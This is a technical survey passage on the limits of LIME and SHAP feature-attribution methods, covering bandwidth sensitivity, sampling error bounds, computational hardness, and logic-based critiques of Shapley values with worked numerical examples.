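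In a test on credit data, halving LIME's bandwidth changed the sign of one coefficient in five. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, trained a random forest on 80% of a German data set of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, and ran LIME on the remaining applicants. They first set the bandwidth to the median distance between applicants, a common rule of thumb, and then halved it. Some of the coefficients that changed sign were probably close to zero, where a change of sign means little, and sampling noise may account for others. Still, both bandwidths are defensible, and the lender has no record of the "true" local effects to help choose between them.

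Amoukou and Brunel also tested LIME on a model that returns $2X_2$ when $X_6$ is zero or below, and $5X_4$ otherwise. LIME gave nonzero scores to $X_1$ and $X_3$, which appear in neither formula. Given Garreau and von Luxburg's result on unused features, those scores are probably noise that more samples would remove. A more serious error is that when an input has a negative $X_6$, LIME will generally give $X_4$ a nonzero score however many samples the user draws. $X_4$ has no effect on such an input, but it does affect the many LIME samples in which $X_6$ is positive.

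### Why two runs disagree

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME twice on the same image with different random seeds and 16,384 samples each time. The two explanations had a Jaccard index below 0.4, on a scale where 1 means identical sets and 0 means sets with nothing in common.

They trace the disagreement to the sample weights. At the default bandwidth for images, 0.25, a sample with one of its 20 patches greyed out has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and a sample with half of them greyed out, which is typical, has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. LIME greys out each patch with probability one half, so only about 2 in 100,000 random samples have at most one patch greyed out. About three in four runs of 16,384 samples would contain no such sample. The regression then has almost no evidence, and the penalty that LIME's software places on large coefficients pulls them towards zero. What remains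 of the coefficients depends on which samples happened to be closest to the original image.

LIME's coefficients are more repeatable for tables than for images because the default bandwidth for tables is much wider. In Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments with 5,000 samples, the results of 100 runs clustered around the values their theory predicted. Their guarantee weakens quickly below a bandwidth of about 1, where it requires an impractical number of samples for more than ten features. The coefficients for tables are not very local, however, whereas the default for images is so local that hardly any samples affect the fit.

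### Repairs

Tan and colleagues' method, GLIME, avoids drawing samples that LIME's weights would then discard. It builds the weights into the sampling, so that each patch stays in the image with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and every sample counts equally. With unlimited samples, it gives the same answer as LIME. For 20 patches and a bandwidth of 0.5, about a quarter of GLIME's samples have exactly one patch missing, compared with 2 in 100,000 of LIME's. At LIME's default bandwidth of 0.25, though, the probability of removing any given patch is about one in ten million. Nearly every sample is then the original image, and two runs would agree mainly because neither has enough altered images to measure the patches' effects. Users therefore still need to choose a sensible bandwidth. GLIME also lets users sample small random changes around the image instead, so that the result no longer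 depends on what replaces a missing patch.

S-LIME, from Gaudel and colleagues, partly darkens image patches instead of removing them, and adds small random amounts to the features of tabular data. The bandwidth sets the size of these changes. As it shrinks, the coefficients approach the model's gradient (its slope in each direction) instead of zero. The researchers compared LIME and S-LIME, each at the bandwidth that gave it the best average fit. In the table, Compas contains data on criminal defendants, and FordA contains time series.

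| Data and model | $R^2$, LIME | $R^2$, s-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Compas, logistic regression | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| FordA, deep neural network | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Diabetes, decision tree | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Compas, random forest | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The gains in $R^2$ are partly to be expected, because s-LIME can sample so close to the input that any smooth function is nearly linear there. The share of the model's features that each method identifies is a more convincing measure. For the logistic regression on the Compas data, where the researchers knew which features the model used, LIME found 52% of them on average and s-LIME found all of them.

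S-LIME helps little or not at all with tree models. A decision tree's output is flat except at its splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a very local explanation correctly shows that small changes have no effect. A borrower whose loan model is a large collection of trees would learn nothing from that. S-LIME also cannot handle text, because a word is either present or absent. The best bandwidth can also vary by input, and it ranged from 0.0001 to 0.02 across three inputs to the same deep network.

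Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that if we know only that a model is differentiable, we cannot infer anything from its exact gradient at one input about its predictions at any finite set of other inputs, however close. The gradient becomes informative once there is a limit on how fast it can change.

Other methods try to make LIME's explanations more stable. DLIME replaces the random samples with training records from the cluster nearest to the input, so repeated runs agree. OptiLIME looks for the bandwidth that best balances fit against variation between runs. Such methods help in deciding whether a run had enough samples, but a perfectly repeatable explanation can still describe the model badly, as does the slope of −0.5 for $x-x^3$ at bandwidth 1, which would pass any stability test.

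### No neighbourhood suits every question

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) argue in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that other explanation methods share this dependence on the neighbourhood. They show that eight methods, including LIME, all fit a linear model to the complex one around the explained input. The methods differ in which inputs count as nearby and in how they measure error. Plain gradients match the model's slope over a vanishingly small region around the input, and SmoothGrad does so over a larger region. LIME and KernelSHAP both switch features on and off and minimise squared error, but they weight the resulting inputs differently. Methods can therefore disagree about a prediction even when each is computed correctly.

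Their "no free lunch" theorem makes the point formally. Let $D$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. Then for any linear explanation, however well it fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its worst error is at least $D$. This is because every linear model is off by at least $D$ at some input, and we can choose a neighbourhood that contains this input. The theorem is less damaging than its name suggests, since the bad neighbourhood may be far from anything the user cares about. But it does mean that the "best" explanation is undefined until someone specifies which changes to the input are of interest.

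Han and colleagues propose a check to help users choose an explanation method. If the model is linear, the explanation should return the model's weights. They fitted a linear regression to World Health Organization data, predicting life expectancy from 20 features of countries, and explained 100 predictions. Gradients and SmoothGrad recovered the weights. LIME and KernelSHAP, in the versions that replace absent features with zero, returned each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues conclude that gradients and similar methods suit continuous data, and that LIME and KernelSHAP suit binary data.

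This check is enough only for people who want to know slopes. If a feature has weight 2 and value 3, increasing it by one unit adds 2, while its current value adds 6 compared with a value of zero. Both numbers are correct, and a borrower could reasonably ask for either.

In another experiment, the researchers took a neural network trained on the same data and changed the features that each method had ranked as least important. If the ranking is good, the prediction should barely change. LIME and KernelSHAP did best when the researchers set those features to zero, and the gradient methods did best when they added random noise. As in the Lending Club experiment that set features to their averages, each method did best on the kind of change it was built around. Such a benchmark needs to use changes that matter to the people receiving the explanations.

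### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin (2018) objects to the whole approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore be wrong about it somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a person facing a decision cannot tell which group their case is in.

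Rudin adds that a surrogate can closely match a model's predictions while computing them differently. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, with race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. A surrogate can use a correlated feature to predict the scores well even if the tool doesn't use that feature.

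The first argument is sound against a surrogate meant to replace the model everywhere, but weaker against LIME, which approximates the model only near one input. For the function $x-x^3$, a slope of 1 is exactly right at zero, even though the line is far off at 2. Users can also check the fit on samples near their own case instead of relying on an overall figure such as 90%, but an $R^2$ of 0.6 or less, as on the wine data, is not reassuring. A Shapley value is a defined summary of the model's outputs, not a replacement for the model, so it can be correct even if no one can reconstruct the model from it. This fits Rudin's suggestion to call such results "summary statistics" or "trends" rather than "explanations".

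Rudin recommends using a model simple enough to read instead, and reports that complex and simple models often don't differ significantly in accuracy on structured data with meaningful features. A three-rule model based only on age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors.

The usual reply is that many large models have no readable equivalent. Nobody has a short list of rules that can match a large image or language model. Günther and colleagues note that post-hoc methods are attractive because they apply to any model without reducing its accuracy. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but argues that designers can still build some forms of it into the network. The reply is therefore strongest for images and text, and much weaker for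 loans and bail.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's proposal to say that, for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, nobody should use a black box unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. Such a proof would be hard to give because it has to cover models that nobody has tried. A weaker requirement would still help the borrower. A lender with five features can fit a logistic regression or a short list of rules in an afternoon, and if it predicts defaults about as well as the collection of trees, there is little reason to approximate the trees with LIME.

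## Sampling error in SHAP values

SHAP avoids one of LIME's problems. KernelSHAP's weights make the linear surrogate's coefficients equal the Shapley values even when the surrogate fits the coalition values badly, as long as the regression uses every coalition. But a model with 20 features has $2^{20}$ coalitions, or about a million, and if a program averages over 100 background records for each one, a single explanation takes about 105 million predictions. Programs therefore evaluate only a sample of coalitions, so their scores contain estimation error.

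### Sampling orders

The simplest method, permutation sampling, follows the definition of the Shapley value directly. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, set it out as follows:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Starting from the empty coalition, add the features one at a time in that order.
3. Record how much the value function changes as each feature joins.
4. Repeat for $M$ random orders and average each feature's contributions.

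In the disease model with independent symptoms, the exact scores are 35 for cough and 30 for fever, but an order that puts cough first gives cough 25 and fever 40. An estimate from ten random orders wrongly ranks fever above cough when seven or more of the orders put cough first, which happens 17% of the time. With 100 orders, the ranking is wrong less than 1% of the time.

Checking completeness does not detect sampling error, because the contributions along any single feature ordering already add up to the right total. KernelSHAP's constraint guarantees the same total.

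A standard bound limits the error. Suppose the value function always lies between 0 and $B$, so that each marginal contribution lies between $-B$ and $B$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in every one of the $d$ scores is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d/\delta)}{M}}.$$

For a model that outputs a probability ($B=1$), with 20 features, $\delta=0.05$ and a target error of 0.05, the logarithm is $\ln 800\approx 6.68$ and $M$ must be about 5,350. Each order takes 20 evaluations of the value function, so the total is about 107,000, roughly a tenth of the number needed for the exact calculation. With 16 features or fewer, the bound requires more evaluations than there are coalitions.

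The bound covers the worst case, but most features' contributions vary far less than it allows. If a feature's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 16 orders are enough for a 95% margin of error of 0.05 on its score. A program can estimate that standard deviation from the contributions it has already sampled, so a standard error is usually more informative than the bound.

Ranking features with close scores takes much more sampling. If two scores may each be off by 0.05, their ranking is certain only when the estimates differ by more than 0.10. The loan model's scores of 0.10 and 0.03 are too close to meet that condition, although their actual confidence intervals were far narrower. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of $M$, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many orders. To guarantee the right ranking of two features whose scores differ by 0.01,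 the bound requires about 535,000 orders, which take ten times as much computation as the exact calculation. An analyst comparing two features should compute a standard error for the difference between their scores, because both scores come from the same orders and their errors are correlated.

### Sampling coalitions

KernelSHAP samples coalitions instead of orders. As *RelShap* (2026) describes, it first draws a size $s$ between 1 and $d-1$, with probability proportional to $1/(s(d-s))$, then picks a coalition of that size at random. For 20 features, 30% of draws have just one feature present or just one absent. The program evaluates the value function on each sampled coalition and fits the regression under the constraint on the total. Each draw gets equal weight in the regression because the sampling follows the kernel's weights. When the budget is large enough to cover every coalition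 of some size, the program evaluates them all instead of sampling. With 20 features, for example, 40 coalitions have just one feature present or just one absent.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that KernelSHAP's error approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows, and gave a formula for its standard deviation, which falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. In a game with four players, the formula matched the spread of 1,000 repeated runs, even with 256 draws per run. This was an easy test, because four players form only 14 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, and 256 draws cover each many times.

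They also compared permutation sampling with KernelSHAP on a game with ten players. Permutation sampling had smaller errors for the same number of draws, but each draw took ten times as many evaluations. After adjusting for this, they favoured KernelSHAP. When the features fall into groups that do not interact with each other, however, permutation sampling gives each group the right total from a single order, which KernelSHAP does not guarantee.

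### Sampling in pairs

A simple improvement is to evaluate each sampled coalition together with its complement, or each order together with its reverse. In the disease model, one order and its reverse give the exact scores. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that this holds for any number of features if the value function has no interactions among three or more of them. Under that condition, about 40 evaluations give exact scores for 20 features.

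This result does not hold for three-way interactions. Suppose the output is 1 when A, B and C are all present and 0 otherwise, so that each feature's exact score is 1/3. Adding the features in the order A, B, C gives all the credit to C, and the reverse order gives it all to A. The paired estimate is therefore 1/2 for A, 1/2 for C and 0 for B.

Mayer and Wüthrich also prove that pairing does not increase KernelSHAP's error for large samples, but they compare equal numbers of pairs and single coalitions, so the paired version gets twice as many evaluations. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) gives both versions the same number of evaluations, using an unbiased form of KernelSHAP, whose estimates are right on average. Pairing helps this form if the product of a coalition's value and its complement's value is positive on average. Models that output probabilities generally meet this condition,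 but models whose outputs can be negative may not.

### Choosing which sizes to sample

KernelSHAP uses a heuristic to choose the sizes of the coalitions it samples. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) replaces it with a rule based on *leverage scores*, which measure how much influence a single row can have on a regression. The paper proves that a coalition of size $s$ has leverage score $1/\binom{d}{s}$, so sampling in proportion to these scores makes every size equally likely. With 20 features, the share of draws with exactly one feature present or exactly one absent falls from 30% to about 11%.

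Their method, Leverage SHAP, also samples in pairs and never evaluates a coalition twice. They compared it with plain KernelSHAP and with the optimised version in the SHAP package, which samples in pairs and avoids some repeats. The table gives the average squared error as a fraction of the squared size of the exact scores, with ten evaluations per feature.

| Data set | Plain KernelSHAP | SHAP package | Leverage SHAP |
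|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| Adult | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| NHANES | 0.054 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

Much of the improvement over plain KernelSHAP comes from pairing, which by itself cut Leverage SHAP's squared error by a factor of about four or more. A squared error of 0.014 means that the typical error is about 12% of the typical score, so the scores of minor features may be mostly noise. All the tests used trees with a depth of at most four, because TreeSHAP can compute their exact scores. Pairing may help less with neural networks, which, unlike these trees, can produce interactions among more than four features.

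Musco and Witter also prove that, for a fixed probability of failure, a number of evaluations of order $d\log d+d/\epsilon$ keeps the squared error below $\epsilon\gamma$ times the squared size of the scores, where $\gamma$ measures how badly an additive model fits the coalition values. A poor fit therefore makes SHAP estimates noisier, but it matters less than for LIME because it leaves the target correct. In their experiments, every regression-based method became less accurate as $\gamma$ grew. The guarantee treats the value function as given, and the proof does not strictly cover their released program, which fixes the number of coalitions of each size in advance.

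In *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for the main part of the error and the number of samples that makes the rest negligible. On the order of $d\log^4 d$ samples are enough for KernelSHAP, and $d\log^2 d$ for Leverage SHAP. For $d = 20$ features, these differ by a factor of nine. The constants are unknown and the proof does not show that KernelSHAP needs the larger number, so we cannot conclude that Leverage SHAP is nine times as efficient. The result assumes a bounded value function and a main error term of order $d$.

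Li and colleagues prove the same bound for unbiased KernelSHAP under either rule for drawing coalition sizes. The best rule lies between the two, with probabilities proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(d-s)}$, but for 20 features it reduces the number of evaluations by only 8%. With this rule and a value function between 0 and 1, about 9,100 evaluations keep the root-mean-square error across the 20 scores below 0.05, with 95% probability. This figure relies on subtracting 0.5 from every coalition's value, which changes no score. It is far lower than 107,000, but the guarantee is weaker because the error in an individual score can exceed 0.05.

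### Where exact values are cheap

Linear models and trees often need no sampling. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) explain which other models share this advantage. They prove that when features are independent, computing the Shapley values is about as hard as computing the model's average output. A decision tree's average output is easy to compute because it is the sum of each leaf's output multiplied by the probability of reaching that leaf.

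For a logistic regression that outputs probabilities, however, the calculation is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The same is true of neural networks built from sigmoid units. But a user can explain the logistic regression's log odds instead of its probability. The log odds are a linear function of the features, so the exact scores take one multiplication per feature.

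Conditional SHAP values are much harder to compute. If the training records serve as the data distribution, computing these values exactly is #P-hard even for models that return one of their inputs. A fast version of TreeSHAP that computes them exactly is therefore very unlikely.

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, show that the interventional version is easier to compute. Its exact scores take polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and ensembles that add up their trees' outputs, even for some distributions with dependent features. For these ensembles, a program can explain each tree separately and sum the scores. When the trees instead vote on a class, the final decision is no longer a sum, and computing exact scores becomes hard. It is also hard for neural networks, even with a single baseline record.

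*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) classifies the problem for tree ensembles as #W[1]-hard in the number of trees. The running time is polynomial for any fixed number of trees, but the hardness result suggests that the exponent has to grow as trees are added.

Useful approximations are still possible, but hardness limits their guarantees. Musco and Witter show that it is NP-hard to guarantee every score to within a constant factor. For example, a value function might be 1 for a single coalition of 10 features out of 20, and 0 for all others. A sample of coalitions will almost certainly miss that one, so the estimated score for every feature will be zero. The relative error is then 100%, even though the exact scores are all smaller than one in a million in absolute value. The guarantees therefore limit the error relative to the range of the value function or the overall size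 of the scores, rather than relative to each score.

### Inputs with thousands of features

A long input to a language model may contain thousands of tokens (words or parts of words). For 5,000 tokens and the same targets as before, the permutation bound gives about 9,800 orders. That is less than twice the number for 20 features, but each order now takes 5,000 evaluations, for a total of about 49 million.

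Scores with an error of 0.05 would also be useless for most tokens. If the output is a probability, 5,000 scores can add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 0.0002. Sampling may still find a few tokens that dominate the prediction, but ranking the others would require a far smaller error. Memory is another constraint, since some estimators store a table with $d^2$ entries. Li and colleagues designed Adalina to need memory proportional only to $d$, and it reduces the error by adapting to the value function as it samples.

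Some recent systems reduce the number of players instead. Chen, Hou and colleagues treat whole sentences as players when they select the passages that a language model should read. They evaluate coalitions with a separate network of three million parameters, which takes much less computation than running the language model. For about ten sentences they use 50 orders, although they recommend more. With 50 orders, the error could be as large as 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to their 95% confidence bound. The 50 orders take about 500 evaluations, while the exact calculation would take only 1,024.

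*SAVOIR* (2026) uses KernelSHAP to divide credit among the utterances in a dialogue. Each coalition is evaluated by simulating several continuations of the conversation, so its value is itself a noisy estimate. Scoring larger units of text makes the calculation feasible, but a sentence's score does not show which of its words mattered.

### What error bars leave out

A program can compute error bars from the spread of the sampled contributions, from Mayer and Wüthrich's formula, or by bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the coalitions and refitting the regression). *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) explains that the ordinary bootstrap ignores the finite number of coalitions. The error should fall to zero as the sample approaches the full set, and the paper proposes two forms of bootstrap that account for this.

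All these methods hold the value function fixed, but in practice the interventional version averages over a limited set of background records. If the model's output has a standard deviation of 0.2 across applicants, an average over 100 of them has a standard error of 0.02. When every coalition uses the same 100 records, sampling more coalitions does not remove this error, and error bars based on the spread between coalitions do not include it. Musco and Witter tested their method with noisy coalition values, but they added random noise to each evaluation, which tends to average out.

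Chen, Hou and colleagues' bound includes a separate term for error in the value function. If every coalition's value is within $\epsilon$ of the correct one, the scores can be off by up to $2\epsilon$ in addition to the sampling error, however large $M$ is. For the patient with correlated symptoms, cough scored 29 under the interventional version and 27.5 under the conditional one. Both calculations use every coalition and the exact probabilities, so both scores have error bars of zero width even though they differ.

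## What exact Shapley values can misstate

If the features are independent, the conditional and interventional versions agree. If a program also evaluates every coalition exactly, the earlier objections no longer apply. But a Shapley explanation still condenses the loan model's 32 coalition values into five scores. This loses little if each feature affects the output separately, but it can lose much more if features *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another.

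### Additive models

In a linear model, a feature's score is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, its coefficient times its distance from the average, because adding the feature to any coalition changes the output by that amount. If a model adds 0.02 to the risk for each recently opened account, and a borrower has opened five when the average is two, the score is 0.06.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extend this to *generalized additive models* (GAMs), which add up a separate curve for each feature, and these curves can bend or jump. A feature's interventional score is the height of its curve at the explained value minus the curve's average height, even if the features are dependent. When they trained a GAM on US census data and ran KernelSHAP with its default settings, the scores for the feature they plotted lay almost exactly on its curve.

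### A product of two features

The function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, where both features average zero, outputs 1 at $x_1=10$ and $x_2=0.1$. With only $x_1$ present, the average output is $10\times 0=0$, and with only $x_2$ present, it is also 0. Whichever feature is added second therefore gets the whole 1, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 0.5. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that in a product of $d$ independent features that average zero, every feature scores $f(x)/d$, however large or small its own value is.

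An equal split is reasonable for some purposes, because replacing either feature with its average brings the output to 0. But the scores are a poor guide to the effect of changing a feature. Raising $x_1$ by 1 adds 0.1 to the output, while raising $x_2$ by 1 adds 10.

The scores also don't show that the features interact. The additive model $0.05x_1+5x_2$ gives the same prediction and the same two scores at this input, but if $x_1$ drops to zero, its output falls to 0.5, while the product's falls to 0. As Bordt and von Luxburg point out, nobody can tell from one prediction's Shapley values whether the model consists of separate effects or complex interactions.

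The equal split depends on both features averaging zero, which means that neither has any effect alone and the whole output comes from their interaction. If both average 1 instead, the four coalition values are 1, 10, 0.1 and 1, and the scores are 4.95 for $x_1$ and −4.95 for $x_2$, which distinguish the high value from the low one. Averages of zero are an extreme case, but analysts often rescale features to average zero before training.

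### The additivity axiom

Kumar and colleagues trace the problem to the additivity axiom. They see no clear meaning in adding two games together, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

Without additivity, other rules are possible, such as giving zero to features that never contribute and dividing the total equally among the rest. In the fever and cough example with independent symptoms, this equal split would give each symptom 32.5 instead of 35 and 30. In a linear model, it would give the same score to every feature whose term differs from its average, which is useless, so Kumar and colleagues accept that additive models need the axiom. They argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for non-additive models as the equal split is for linear ones.

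This goes too far, because the Shapley values for the fever and cough model still reflect the larger separate effect of cough, even though the model contains an interaction. Additivity also has a clear meaning for an ensemble that sums its trees' outputs, where it lets a program explain each tree separately. Rejecting additivity would not rule out the Shapley value either, because the same scores follow from consistency in Lundberg and Lee's theorem once symmetry is added to its assumptions.

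In the product example, the two features make identical marginal contributions, so symmetry and completeness require equal scores even without additivity. Any rule that keeps those two properties and this value function will give each feature 0.5. Showing the interaction requires more than one number per feature.

### Features that fix a prediction

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare Shapley values with a logic-based definition of feature relevance. A set of feature values is *sufficient* for a classifier's prediction if no change to the other features can alter that prediction. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any member makes it insufficient. A feature is *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

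One of their classifiers has three binary features, with all eight inputs equally likely. It returns $x_2$ if $x_1=1$, and $x_3$ if $x_1=0$. The table gives the coalition values for two inputs.

| Features present | Input (1, 0, 1), output 0 | Input (1, 1, 1), output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_2$ | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| $x_3$ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| $x_1,x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1,x_3$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
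| $x_2,x_3$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| all | 0 | 1 |

For the input (1, 0, 1), the values $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$ form the only minimal set that guarantees an output of 0, so $x_3$ is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is nevertheless 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8. It adds 1/4 when it joins first (a third of the orders) or after $x_2$ but before $x_1$ (a sixth), and nothing once $x_1$ is present.

For the input (1, 1, 1), there are two minimal sets, $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$, so all three features are relevant. Yet $x_1$ has a Shapley value of zero, because it adds 1/4 when it joins $x_2$ alone, subtracts 1/4 when it joins $x_3$ alone, and changes nothing otherwise.

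Huang and Marques-Silva list four such conflicts and count how many of the 65,536 functions of four binary features show each one. A function counts if the conflict occurs at any of its 16 inputs, so the last column, calculated from their counts, is an upper limit on the share of function-input pairs with that conflict.

| Conflict | Functions with a conflict | Function–input pairs, at most |
|---|---|---|
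| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4% |
| A relevant feature scores zero while an irrelevant one does not | 4.0% | 0.5% |

Most of these functions are arbitrary truth tables that no training process would produce. Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six benchmark data sets. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 3% to 59% of inputs, depending on the data set, but no relevant feature scored zero. The labels in these data sets follow logical rules such as parity, so interactions between features are probably stronger than in most credit or medical data.

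A follow-up by Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proves that functions with arbitrarily many features can show all four conflicts, so the conflicts are not limited to small examples. But the proof gives little indication of how common they are. With four features, it guarantees 249 functions in which an irrelevant feature has a nonzero score, while the full count found 65,320.

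### Should an irrelevant feature score zero?

Huang and Marques-Silva defend their standard partly by appeal to simplicity, arguing that if a smaller set of values already guarantees the prediction, there is no reason to mention the others. They also cite a claim by Štrumbelj and Kononenko that a feature with no influence on the prediction receives a contribution of zero. The dummy axiom does not require a zero contribution for $x_3$, because $x_3$ determines the classifier's output whenever $x_1=0$.

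Still, $x_3$'s score of 1/8 is misleading for the input (1, 0, 1), because changing $x_3$ has no effect as long as $x_1=1$. The score comes entirely from coalitions without $x_1$, where the average includes cases with $x_1=0$. Other rules that switch between features have the same problem.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give another example that supports their standard less well. Their classifier has four binary features and returns 1 only if $x_1=0$ and exactly one of the other three features is 1. At the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0. It stays 0 whatever the value of $x_1$, because $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are all 0. So $x_1$ is irrelevant, but its Shapley value of 0.17 is the largest in absolute value. The other features have values of −0.12 each.

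The positive score reflects a real advantage, because $x_1=0$ pushes the output towards 1. Suppose that an output of 1 means approval. An applicant with $x_1=0$ can get approved by changing any one of the other three features, while an applicant with $x_1=1$ cannot get approved without changing $x_1$. Learning that $x_1=0$ raises the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence of the score on the grounds that $x_1$ plays no role in either fixing or changing the prediction, but their logical standard leaves out the applicant's advantage.

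Relevance is also binary, so a feature can count as relevant because of a single combination of values among millions, even if that combination never occurs in practice. When features are dependent, a guarantee over the whole input space must cover impossible records, such as husbands who have never married. If a model outputs a probability, someone has to decide how large a change counts as a different prediction.

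Logical relevance is useful to an engineer who must show that a shutdown decision holds whatever a faulty sensor reports. It is much less useful for comparing how strongly features usually affect an output, which is closer to what Shapley values measure. The conflicts between logical relevance and Shapley values show that a feature with a zero score can still matter to a prediction, but not that Shapley values are wrong for every purpose.

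### Changing the value function

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the value function rather than the Shapley value for misleading scores. Their example has two binary features, with all four inputs equally likely. The model returns 1 whenever $x_1=1$, 1.5 for the input (0, 1), and −0.5 for (0, 0). At the input (1, 1), $x_1$ gets a score of 0 and $x_2$ gets 0.25, even though $x_2$ has no effect when $x_1=1$. They show that replacing absent features with values from a single baseline record can produce the same kind of result.

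Their main alternative gives a coalition the value 1 if its features guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley formula stays the same. Under this value function, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Here are the results for the three-feature classifier:

| Input and value function | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1), average output | −1/4 | −3/8 | 1/8 |
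| (1, 0, 1), guarantee | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1), average output | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| (1, 1, 1), guarantee | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The new scores always add to 1, so they no longer show how far the prediction is from the average. They are also never negative, so a reader cannot tell whether a feature pushed the output up or down. And they are harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard even for a class of logic circuits whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time.

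A version that needs less computation, sSHAP, replaces the model with a function that returns 1 if the model's prediction matches the one being explained and 0 otherwise, then runs the usual SHAP software on that function. Across all 112 inputs to six small decision trees with more than two possible outputs, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and sSHAP did so for none. For a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, however, the replacement either leaves the exact scores unchanged or reverses their signs, so it cannot remove the conflicts in the three-feature example.

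### Reporting interactions separately

Another repair keeps the original value function but reports more numbers. For two features $i$ and $j$, the joint effect beyond their separate effects is

$$v(\{i,j\})-v(\{i\})-v(\{j\})+v(\varnothing).$$

Bordt and von Luxburg show that an ordinary Shapley value is the feature's separate effect plus half of each two-way effect that involves it, a third of each three-way effect, and so on.

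This explains both odd scores in the three-feature classifier. At (1, 1, 1), $x_1$ has no separate effect but has joint effects of 1/4 with $x_2$ and −1/4 with $x_3$. Half of each goes to $x_1$, and the halves cancel. At (1, 0, 1), $x_3$ has a separate effect of 1/4 and a joint effect of −1/4 with $x_1$. These sum to 0, as they should, but the Shapley value gives half of the joint effect to $x_1$, which leaves $x_3$ with 1/8. In the product example, the separate effects are both 0 and the joint effect is 1.

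Bordt and von Luxburg's *n-Shapley values* report effects for groups of up to $n$ features. Setting $n=1$ gives the ordinary Shapley values, and setting $n=d$ gives the complete breakdown. Two other methods, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, also score groups up to a chosen size. If the model has no interactions among more than $n$ features, and the features are independent or the value function is interventional, all three methods give the same scores and recover the model's components exactly. If the model has larger interactions, the methods distribute them among the smaller groups in different ways, so the user must again choose a definition.

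Explanations that include interactions also grow quickly with the number of features. With 20 features, there are 20 separate effects, 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the complete breakdown has over a million terms. The loan model has only five features, so its separate effects and pairs come to 15 numbers, which a loan officer could read but a borrower might not.

Stopping at pairwise interactions may leave out much of what the model does. Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest trained on census income data relied on interactions among many features at once. Such interactions are also hard to measure because each one combines many coalition values, each estimated by averaging over background data. On artificial functions of ten features, Bordt and von Luxburg could measure a three-way interaction precisely with enough samples. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction,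 but measuring it precisely would have taken prohibitively many samples. With too few samples, the estimates showed effects among smaller groups of features where none existed.

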